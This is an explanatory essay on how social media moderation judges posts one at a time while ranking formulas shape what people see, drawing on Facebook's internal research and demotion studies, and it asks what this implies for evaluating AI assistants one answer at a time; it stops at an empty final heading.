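# Judging posts one by one while the feed does the harm: what social media teaches about evaluating AI assistants

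## What does it mean to judge posts one by one, and what does that leave out?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X show each user a feed, a scrolling list of other people's posts that software assembles for that user. A moderation system looks for and removes posts that break the platform's rules, while a ranking system (also called a recommender system) picks and orders the posts each user sees. Much of the public argument about social media has been about moderation, including which posts it wrongly removed or wrongly left up. Critics later blamed many of the same harms on ranking instead. The distinction also matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers mostly test them one answer at a time.

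### Whether a post may stay

Item-level moderation means deciding for each post, taken alone, whether it breaks a rule and what to do with it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bases these decisions on written rules called the Community Standards, which cover subjects such as nudity, bullying, terrorism and the sale of drugs and firearms. Machine-learning models called classifiers estimate the chance that a post breaks a particular rule. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), separate software then uses that estimate to decide whether to take an action such as deleting the post, demoting it (leaving it up but showing it to fewer people) or sending it to a human reviewer.

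A classifier gives each post a score, so someone has to choose the score at which posts are removed. A post with a 0.8 chance of being hate speech is removed if the threshold is 0.7 but stays up if it is 0.9. A lower threshold catches more real violations but also removes more innocent posts. Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. In 2025 it began to require more confidence before removing a post, among other changes, and it reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its mistakes in the United States.

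Human reviewers handle the posts that the software cannot settle. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer gets a queue of posts to evaluate individually. Reviewers sometimes also get context to help them interpret a post, for instance that a word long used as a racial slur can also be a form of self-empowerment. Meta's description does not include reviewers looking at what else a given reader saw that week.

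People can appeal when their posts are taken down. Human reviewers will probably make a smaller share of the initial decisions in future. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people still writing the rules and making the hardest decisions. But most decisions are still about a single post or account.

To find out whether all this works, Meta relies above all on prevalence, the share of all content views that fall on rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. Each rule-breaking post counts in proportion to its views, so one that nobody opens adds nothing, however vile it is. Facebook (2021) described prevalence as its most important metric. The company found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, but it reasoned,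 sensibly, that this figure doesn't count the hate speech it never found.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who work at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, write the quantity as a formula in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. For a given day:

prevalence = Σⱼ CⱼYⱼ / Σⱼ Cⱼ

Here Cⱼ is the number of views that post j received, and Yⱼ is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Nobody can label every post, so platforms estimate the figure from a sample. Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain very few. Pinterest therefore oversamples posts that its safety models score as risky, has a language model label the sampled posts, and then weights each one to correct for the oversampling. In three policy areas, the oversampling yielded roughly 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views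 alone.

The resulting numbers are small. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21%, or about one view in 500. These figures also depend on how reviewers label posts. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reported an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and attributed it to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work.

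Moderation does take reach into account. Prevalence counts views, so it rises if the ranking system pushes a rule-breaking post to more people. Meta also prioritizes posts for human review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. But the prevalence formula multiplies each post's views by Yⱼ, which is zero for a permitted post, so that post adds nothing to the numerator whether ten people see it or ten million. Prevalence is also an average over all views, so it doesn't show whether violating views are concentrated among a few people. Ten violating views in 10,000 come to 0.1% whether ten people see one such post each or one person sees all ten.

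### Who sees it, and how often

Platforms rank posts because they have far more of them than anyone will look at. Instagram introduced a ranked feed after finding that people missed 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023). An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, describes how ranking works, which is much the same on all the large platforms.

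First the system gathers candidates, cutting the available posts down to a few hundred. It does this quickly and roughly, because the user is waiting. For each candidate a model then predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The predictions rest mainly on past behaviour: how did similar users respond to similar posts? The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts from the highest score to the lowest. Some adjustments follow, for instance to stop one prolific author from filling the whole feed. The core of it fits on one line:

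score = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ

In this formula, pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k on the post, and wₖ is the weight on that action. A model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company usually choose the weights, deciding which actions count and how much. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, react, comment, share or keep watching. Facebook has used a weighted sum of this kind since 2018, while YouTube ranks videos by how long it expects the user to spend on them.

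An invented example shows how much a single weight can affect which post ranks first in a feed. The system is ranking three posts: a friend's holiday photo, a notice about a new school bus timetable, and an argument that cyclists should stay off main roads. All three are within the rules. The system predicts only two actions, likes and comments, and the weight on a like is always 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, comment weight 1 | Score, comment weight 5 |
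|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Bus timetable | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Cyclists | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

With a comment weight of 1, the photo ranks first and the argument about cyclists ranks last. Raising the weight to 5 reverses the order. The three posts tie at a weight of 3⅓, and the argument ranks first at any higher weight. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both columns.

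Now suppose that 1,000 users share these probabilities, and that all of them see the top post, half see the second and a fifth see the third. Raising the comment weight takes the post about cyclists from 200 views to 1,000 and the photo from 1,000 to 200. The total is 1,700 views either way. None of the posts breaks the rules, so prevalence is zero both before and after the change. A flawless moderation team would approve all three posts in both cases and report the same figures.

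Real systems have many more terms. In August 2026 X released the code behind its "For You" feed, including the ranking and the filter for problematic content, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions for every candidate post. In that release a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take the action, so the −234 does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some readers concluded. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. The formula that the company published in 2023, when it was still Twitter, had the same form, with replies as the most important signal, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From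 Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*.

Researchers disagree about how well "engagement" describes what platforms are after. Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, object that the word leaves out a good deal, since platforms also survey users about whether a post was worth their time, and Instagram bars some sensationalist or misleading posts from recommendation however much engagement they attract. They have a stake in the question, but they seem right about the mechanism. A predicted survey answer can be added to a post's score as one more term, and the formula doesn't require a company to reward quarrels. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also acknowledges many secondary considerations, but still treats predicted engagement as the core logic. Settling the question for a particular platform would require knowing its weights, which most companies do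 not publish.

The two systems also overlap. Ranking can use a classifier's hate-speech score to lower a post in the feed without anyone removing it. On X, according to JOPR, a separate set of rules determines whether a post may appear at all, and those rules are stricter for people who don't follow the author, so the same post can reach a follower but never a stranger. These overlaps mostly concern posts that a classifier has already marked as suspect. For ordinary posts, which are the great majority, moderation decides only whether they may be on the platform. Even if it made every one of those decisions correctly, ranking would still determine who sees each post and how often.

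System-level harm arises from the way many items are selected, ordered and repeated, and need not be visible in any one item. The cyclists example shows only that a review of the three posts would miss any damage the new order did. It does not show that there was damage, since the town may have needed that argument. The table also holds the posts fixed, but in real life authors notice what gets attention and write more of it, so ranking influences what people post, as Arcamona and colleagues point out. That makes cause and effect hard to separate. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, many of the troubles of social media come from users and algorithms acting on each other, and researchers are not close to being able to observe and explain those feedback loops in full.

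### Judging answers one by one

AI assistants are usually evaluated one answer at a time, much as social media posts are moderated one at a time, even though an assistant writes its own replies instead of choosing among other people's posts. In this per-response evaluation, a human rater, or a second AI model with written guidelines, reads a user's request and the assistant's answer. The rater then scores the answer for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, or picks the better of two answers. Developers average these scores over large sets of requests to compare versions of an assistant, and they also use them in training.

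People, however, may come back to the same assistant every day for months. A trajectory, as the term is used here, is the sequence of a user's exchanges with an assistant, together with the changes that follow in the user. An average over single answers doesn't measure trajectories, just as prevalence doesn't measure the combined effect of one person's feed. This doesn't show that any harm is being missed, and feeds may be a poor comparison, since a feed arrives unasked and an assistant mostly replies to questions. Can an assistant's answers add up to harm when each one would pass review, and does the record of social media help anyone find that harm or rule it out?

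## What did Facebook's own research, disclosed in 2021, find about its ranking?

Facebook spent years studying the effects of its own ranking, and much of that research became public in 2021 because Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied it. She had worked on political misinformation and then on counterespionage, and she left in May 2021 with tens of thousands of internal documents. Her lawyers used them in at least eight complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories from the documents that September. Haugen revealed her name in October and testified to the US Senate and the UK Parliament. On 25 October, two consortia of news organisations, one American and one European, began publishing their own reports at an agreed hour, according to NBC San Diego.

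Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, made separate disclosures in 2020. According to Just Security, she had identified dozens of countries where politicians were using the platform to mislead the public. That is mainly an enforcement problem, whereas many of Haugen's documents concern ranking. Others cover subjects such as Instagram's effects on teenagers and the exemption of well-known users from the rules.

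The documents are working papers, and some are stronger evidence than others. Some report large experiments, while others give one employee's opinion, with colleagues disagreeing in the comments. Haugen chose what to copy, and Facebook objected that people were using the leaked data to create a false narrative about its work. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, made 37 of the documents public.

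### What counted as a meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being, and he expected users to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less public motive in the documents, though both motives may have been sincere. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

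The new target was meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted count of what people did in response to posts. Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts the authors would go on to write. So the weights partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting. For the first half of 2018 the scale was:

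| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report the same scale except for event replies, which they put at 5 or 30 points depending on the kind of reply. Roughly, a comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

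On this scale, a comment's points did not depend on what it said. Between strangers, a five-word comment earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points whether it was abuse or condolence, while a like earned 0.3. Haugen told the UK Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) inquiry that hate speech and bullying could count as meaningful interactions until November 2020.

The feed now ranked posts by predicted MSI. Part of that prediction, which staff called "downstream MSI", concerned people other than the viewer. A post moved up in someone's feed if the model predicted further comments and reshares as it spread to her friends and then to theirs. It could therefore rank high in her feed even if she had little interest in it.

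Company researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", so rewarding long chains of resharing was likely to favour such material. In early tests, less false content spread when staff reduced the downstream term for posts about health and civic matters (Facebook's word for politics and social issues). Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other posts. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

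Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal document, proposed a wider, one-month trial in countries at risk of violence. For one group of users, Facebook would remove the downstream reshare prediction from the ranking of all posts. For a second group, it would slow down posts that were moving quickly along a reshare chain, and for a third it would demote reshares two or more steps from the original. Staff chose to work on ranking because fact-checkers and classifiers covered these countries poorly, and because a change to how all posts spread seemed easier to defend than "judgement calls on individual pieces of content". A colleague who asked whether the evidence held outside the United States was told that limits on deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

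MSI mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent declined, while Metz, drawing on a research note from November 2019, lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since the company had already counted likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had run three tests before the launch.

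### The angry reaction

The best-known weight is the one on the angry emoji. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported that Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes from 2017 and as four from 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Proposals to give anger a lower weight than the other emotions still failed that year. One employee argued that anger is a "core human emotion", and another that protest movements against corrupt regimes might depend on posts that provoke it. In 2020 Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 likes, and that September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

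Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly criticises the "five points for anger" framing, because Facebook had given all the emoji the same weight. Anger was also the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry clicks would come to about 2 billion points a week and the "love" clicks to 55 billion. But these totals don't show how much the weight mattered to the posts where angry clicks were concentrated. When Facebook set the weight for anger to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site didn't change. This is among the stronger findings in the documents because it concerns what happened after a change in ranking.

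Facebook has changed its feed many times since, so the 2018 weights are not a guide to what it does now. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers later changes that made news less visible.

### What parties and publishers did about it

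In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told the company about the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". According to Metz, parties also said that engagement with positive and policy posts had fallen dramatically. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

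This is testimony, and the 80% is one team's estimate of its own output. Campaign staff have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their insults. But parties in several countries gave much the same account, even though it did them little credit, and it fits a ranking that counted one comment as thirty likes. If they were right, the new ranking changed what parties wrote as well as what users saw. A moderator comparing the Polish party's posts from 2017 and 2019 might have found nothing to remove in either year.

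Publishers complained too. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". His example was a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had a stake in the matter, because BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. But a Facebook researcher then checked BuzzFeed's links and found that those with more negative comments also got more clicks, and the same was true of 13 other publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that either caused the other, since a divisive subject could attract both.

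A small number of very active users also strongly influenced what spread. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), published a year before Haugen's disclosures, reported that someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence on the ranking than someone who did so with 15, and that the most active accounts were much more partisan than average. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led a News Feed team, proposed reducing the spread of posts that these users disproportionately favoured. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, worried about its effect on publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weighting by 80%.

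Facebook's general answer was that polarization has other causes. A company spokeswoman told CBS News that it had been growing in the United States for decades before Facebook existed, and was falling in some countries where internet and Facebook use had risen. This is a good reply to the claim that Facebook created the divisions, but it doesn't address the parties' complaint, which was about what they found it worthwhile to post. The internal findings do not show that voters' opinions changed. Outside researchers later ran experiments on that question.

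### Recommended groups and pages

Facebook also recommends groups and pages, using tools that are separate from the News Feed but determine some of what later appears in it. The most quoted finding about these tools predates MSI. In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, studied large German political groups and found extremist content thriving in more than a third of them. Her presentation said that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features.

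That figure shows that many people joined extremist groups through the tools, but not that the tools favoured such groups. If 64% of joins to gardening clubs or football groups also came from the same tools, the system was enlarging groups of every kind. Some people would also have found the extremist groups without the recommendations. Still, a company might not want to promote extremist groups even if it promoted them no more than other groups. Facebook told Horwitz and Seetharaman that it had "learned a lot since 2016", and Zuckerberg said in 2020 that the company tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarizing.

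In a later study, Facebook researchers created test accounts that followed verified, mainstream conservative pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump. Facebook began recommending polarizing material within a day and conspiracy pages after two days. According to CNN (2021), in less than a week it recommended QAnon, the conspiracy theory in which Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers. Such a test can show what the system will recommend to someone with given interests, but not how many real users received or accepted those recommendations.

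### How much hate speech Facebook caught

The most damaging numbers in the disclosures concern weak moderation, not ranking. In an internal post from September 2019, published by Gizmodo, an employee estimated that Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech. In 2021, researchers raised the estimate to "as little as 3-5%" and put the figure for violence and incitement at about 0.6%, as quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*. Human reviewers had too much material to check, and the classifiers struggled with posts whose meaning depended on context.

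The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) noted that Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. These figures don't contradict each other, because they have different denominators. Suppose people publish 10,000 hateful posts and Facebook deletes 400, of which its software found 388 before any user reported them. The company can then truthfully say that its software found 97% of the posts it removed before users reported them, although it removed only 4% of the hateful posts. If all the hateful posts together account for 500 of every million views, prevalence is 0.05%.

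Facebook gave exactly that figure for prevalence in October 2021, down by almost half in three quarters. It argued that prevalence was the fairer measure, partly because a count of deletions leaves out the doubtful posts that it demotes instead. Facebook has a point about the measurement, since the 3–5% figure doesn't account for how many people saw each post.

Haugen doubted the prevalence numbers because Facebook was so bad at detecting hate speech. This objection seems weak, since the estimate comes from a labelled sample and not from what the classifiers catch. She also made the familiar objection that an average hides concentration. She had founded a project at Facebook that sorted users into communities by interest, and she told the UK Parliament that 4% of these communities were getting 80% of the misinformation. She said that hate speech was similar.

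In the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Kids Online* hearing, Haugen used the enforcement estimates to argue against engagement-based ranking. She said that such ranking favours posts that provoke extreme reactions. Facebook's defence was that its AI would find and remove the dangerous ones, but by its own estimates the AI missed nearly all of them. The estimates undermine that defence, but they aren't evidence that ranking favours provocative posts. That claim depends on other findings, such as those about reshares and angry reactions.

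Ranking could also defeat moderation directly. The average post had a ranking score of a few hundred, and Facebook usually demoted a suspect post by halving its score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Demoting such a post would achieve nothing even if the classifier had judged it correctly.

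### What happened without ranking

Facebook had tested something close to showing posts in the order people publish them, an obvious remedy if ranking by engagement does harm. In February 2018 a researcher all but switched off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) revealed the test. According to Kantrowitz's account, quoted in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), those users hid 50% more posts and their engagement dropped significantly. Posts from Facebook Groups rose to the top of their feeds. Facebook also made more money from these users as they scrolled, which is some evidence against the idea that it ranks posts only for revenue, though a short test can't show whether they would have stayed.

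Groups are a large part of the explanation. Haugen told the UK Parliament that a group with half a million members might produce 500 or 1,000 posts a day, of which the ranking shows perhaps three to any one member. Without ranking, all of those posts compete with posts from friends and family, and the most frequent posters get the most attention. Haugen had told senators on 5 October that it was "just not true" that people would like Facebook less if it stopped picking posts for them. Three weeks later in London, she granted that with groups of that size "you are not going to like it". She proposed redesigning the groups as well, for instance by splitting them into smaller rooms as they fill up, as the chat service Discord does.

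In a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", one of the documents that Cameron and colleagues released, a Facebook employee answered "Probably". The employee called the evidence "extensive, and nearly universal", because usage fell at once wherever Facebook disabled ranking. But ranking had also given people little reason not to add a friend, since a dull friend's posts would rarely appear. As a result, people had accumulated contacts and groups that they could tolerate only with a filter. Disabling ranking for these people shows how they use Facebook without it, but not how people would use a network that had grown up without ranking. Users can now choose a "Following" feed with the newest posts first, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, but the posts still come from accounts they followed while Facebook was ranking their feeds.

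Hiding a post is also a sign of annoyance, and people can be annoyed by a harmless feed or enjoy one full of lies. The test turned ranking off for only one user in 2,000, so political parties in Poland and Spain had no reason to write their posts differently. It could show what those users did with an unranked feed, but not whether parties would have become less negative if everyone had one.

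## Why do posts near the rules draw more engagement, and does showing them less help?

In November 2018, ten months after Facebook began tuning its feed for meaningful social interactions, Mark Zuckerberg published a note called "A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement", which discussed borderline content, meaning posts that come close to breaking a rule without breaking it. Zuckerberg wrote that the closer a post gets to breaking a rule, the more people engage with it on average, even when they later tell Facebook they didn't like it. His examples, in the copy that Facebook staff emailed to the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020), were photos with revealing clothing or suggestive poses and offensive posts that fell just short of Facebook's definition of hate speech.

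Zuckerberg presented this as a fact about people, telling reporters on a call that day that cable news and tabloids show the same pattern (Facebook, 2018). But in a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a post that attracts more comments also reaches more people. Authors who want an audience therefore have a reason to come as close to breaking the rules as they can, which Zuckerberg called a "basic incentive problem".

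### Why not ban more?

Facebook writes its own rules, so it could move the line between allowed and prohibited posts. Zuckerberg acknowledged that this was sometimes worth considering, but said posts near the line seemed to get more engagement wherever the company drew it.

He didn't explain why, but one possible reason is that engagement keeps rising as posts get more provocative. Suppose we rate how provocative posts are from 0 to 10. If the rules ban everything above 8, the most engaging permitted posts are the 8s. If the rules ban everything above 6, the most engaging are the 6s. In both cases, authors who want attention do best just inside the line. The stricter rule does make the most provocative permitted posts milder, but it does so by deleting everything between 6 and 8.

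People may also be attracted partly by the line itself, because they enjoy seeing someone get away with something. If so, a 6 would become more exciting once a stricter rule had removed the 7s, and the rule would achieve less. The note's wording fits both explanations. Under either one, people still have an incentive to post close to the line after it moves.

### How strong a demotion has to be

Zuckerberg's remedy was to demote borderline posts, a middle option between leaving them up and removing them. Classifiers would detect these posts, and the feed would show them to fewer people the closer they came to breaking the rules. An AI assistant has a similar middle option when it gives a partial answer instead of a full one or a refusal.

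Whether this removes the incentive depends on how steep the demotion is. Let x be a post's closeness to the line, E(x) the engagement it attracts, and m(x) the share of its reach that it keeps after demotion. If reach is otherwise proportional to engagement, then:

reach(x) = E(x) · m(x)

Reach falls toward the line only where m falls proportionally faster than E rises, or in calculus terms where −m′(x)/m(x) > E′(x)/E(x). In this invented example, a post just inside the line draws twice the engagement of a tame one:

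| Post | Engagement | Reach kept, weak demotion | Resulting reach | Reach kept, strong demotion | Resulting reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the line | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Halfway | 140 | 85% | 119 | 65% | 91 |
| Just inside the line | 200 | 70% | 140 | 30% | 60 |

The weak version cuts the reach of the most provocative post by 30%, but that post still reaches more people than the others. Readers are somewhat better off because fewer of them see it, but its author would still lose reach by writing something milder. A 70% cut reverses the order, and the break-even point here is 50%. In general, a post with n times the engagement of a tame one needs a cut of more than 1 − 1/n to reach fewer people than the tame one.

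Real feeds are more complicated because platforms usually reduce a post's ranking score, not its views. A post whose score is cut from 200 to 140 still ranks above one with a score of 100, so it may not lose any places. Facebook found an extreme case of this in 2019, when a post with a score of a billion stayed at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

Sharing, by contrast, amplifies the effect of a demotion. Suppose a post starts with 100 viewers, and every 100 viewers bring in 80 more, for 500 views in all. If demotion cuts both numbers by 30%, the post starts with 70 viewers, every 100 of them bring in 56, and the total falls to about 160, a 68% cut. So a company can't work out the effect of a demotion from its nominal size and has to measure the change in views.

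### What the platforms did

*Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) gives the fullest account of how demotion works in practice. A platform can leave a post out of the pool the feed recommends from, rank it lower within that pool, or do either only for some users, such as teenagers. Facebook seems to use the same classifiers for demotion as for removal, deleting the posts with the highest scores and demoting those just below. YouTube trained a separate classifier on the judgments of human raters, who had extra time for each video and were encouraged to look up its claims.

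In September 2021 Facebook published its Content Distribution Guidelines, a list of what it demotes. The list had 28 categories, including news articles without a clear author (Tobitt, 2021, *Facebook shares publisher dos and don’ts to avoid content demotion*). No internet platform had released such a comprehensive set of ranking policies before, but New America objected in *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* (2021) that Facebook hadn't disclosed how demotion affected the spread of harmful posts. In the formula's terms, Facebook had listed the kinds of post for which m was below 1 but hadn't given the values of m.

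In January 2019, YouTube said it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting miracle cures or a flat earth. The videos would stay on the site, where subscribers and people searching could still find them. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported that by December the company had made over 30 changes, and Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when YouTube recommended them from channels they didn't subscribe to. The company said borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of US watch time, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On ‘Borderline’ Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%*.

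The 70% drop is large enough that the changes probably contributed to it. But YouTube compared four weeks in September and October with January, without a control group, so the figure also reflects anything else that changed that year. It leaves out viewing through subscriptions and searches. YouTube also decides which videos count as borderline, and Gillespie notes that this makes such claims nearly impossible for outsiders to confirm.

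A company can demote posts without losing its audience. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on public evidence and a workshop with people from seven large platforms. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook tried the reverse, removing many quality adjustments from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. The adjustments that mattered most concerned clickbait and ad-filled sites, so this is only indirect evidence about posts that come close to breaking the rules.

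Demotion can also fail without anyone outside the company noticing. From October 2021 to March 2022, a fault in Facebook's ranking affected up to half of all News Feed views, according to Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months*, which drew on a report by The Verge. Views of misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked rose by up to 30%. The system also failed to demote nudity, violence and Russian state media. Engineers noticed the surge early but couldn't find the cause for months.

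A Meta spokesperson said the fault had no meaningful long-term effect on what people saw because few posts are eligible for demotion. The spokesperson gave no data, as Carpenter (2022) complained in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. The 30% figure gives a rough estimate of the demotion's strength. If the fault switched demotion off, then demotion normally cut those posts' views by about 23% (1 − 1/1.3). The real cut may have been larger, because the fault did not reach every feed. But a 23% cut would reverse the incentive only if debunked posts drew less than 1.3 times the engagement of ordinary ones.

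### Is the engagement curve real?

Zuckerberg's note illustrated the pattern with graphs that, according to Gillespie, look mathematical but are not. Facebook did not publish the research behind them. Gillespie also doubts the idea itself, calling it "a very specific theory of culture and taste". He adds that blaming human nature lets Facebook act responsibly without admitting responsibility.

There is a good deal of evidence for something similar. Many of the workshop participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement scored lower on their platforms' measures of quality, especially for politics and health. Facebook surveyed users about whether posts were good or bad for the world, and its internal analysis found that posts in the top 1–2% by reach were rated "bad for the world" more often than usual and "good" less often. Outside researchers have found related patterns in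 sharing. In a 2021 meta-analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, each additional moral-emotional word made a tweet 12% more likely to be shared. In another study, people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own.

Correlations of this kind can mislead because feeds already select what people see. Suppose a feed shows only posts that are either very engaging or very good. Among those posts, the less engaging ones will all be good, so quality and engagement will seem to conflict even if they are unrelated across all posts. Cunningham and colleagues raise this problem themselves, but the participants still thought there was often enough evidence of a real conflict.

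Two studies found the opposite pattern, with more low-quality material in chronological feeds than in ranked ones. On Twitter, for example, users with a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" tweets. But the ranked feeds in both studies included adjustments for quality, so these results may show that the adjustments work, and we can learn little from them about what ranking by engagement alone would favour.

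None of this evidence measures how far a post is from a rule. It makes a rise in engagement near the rules plausible for many kinds of provocative post, which is enough for the argument about incentives. Only Facebook's own statements support the claim that this pattern shifts when a rule changes, and Cunningham and colleagues can only quote Zuckerberg for it. Facebook could have tested the claim directly many times by tightening a rule in some countries but not others, then comparing how much engagement the newly borderline posts got in each group.

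### Objections to demotion

An author can usually tell when a platform has deleted a post, but a demoted post stays up and reaches fewer readers, so its author may never learn that there is anything to appeal. Gillespie considers this especially troubling because platforms were not reporting individual demotions or their extent. Companies have some reason for discretion, since spammers would learn from a full account of what triggers a demotion, but that doesn't justify hiding the decision from everyone else. There has been some progress in Europe, where *Beyond Removal* (2025) studied reductions in visibility using a public database created under the EU's Digital Services Act.

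Outsiders can't easily detect demotion either. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) examined videos about Donald Trump and about Israel and Palestine. The videos it classed as oppositional got more likes, shares and saves per view than the others, and it found no sign that they had less reach. It concluded that an energetic audience was a more likely explanation than suppression, but acknowledged that engagement alone can't rule suppression out, since a platform could demote the posts that provoke strong reactions.

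Gillespie argues that a demoted post has no "normal" reach to compare against, because a post's audience tomorrow depends partly on who sees it today. This seems right for a single post, but with a large group of posts, a company can exempt some at random from demotion and compare their average reach with that of the rest. The result might be very useful to a regulator, though it would be of little use to an author with a complaint about their own post.

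The plan in Zuckerberg's note depends, as he acknowledged, on AI that can identify harmful content, but by Facebook's own later estimates its systems missed nearly all hate speech. Demotion can work with less certainty than deletion, since a post demoted by mistake loses some readers but stays up. Acting on less certainty also means more mistakes, and people whose posts are wrongly demoted may not find out.

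The most important objection for judging systems is that demotion still judges posts one at a time. It doesn't protect someone who sees fifty permitted posts about dieting if none of them comes close to breaking a rule. Gillespie calls demotion a corrective that takes the underlying system for granted. Posts still spread by engagement, and the platform holds a few of them back. Changing how much comments and shares count in the ranking would avoid having to judge single posts.

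### Meta's retreat

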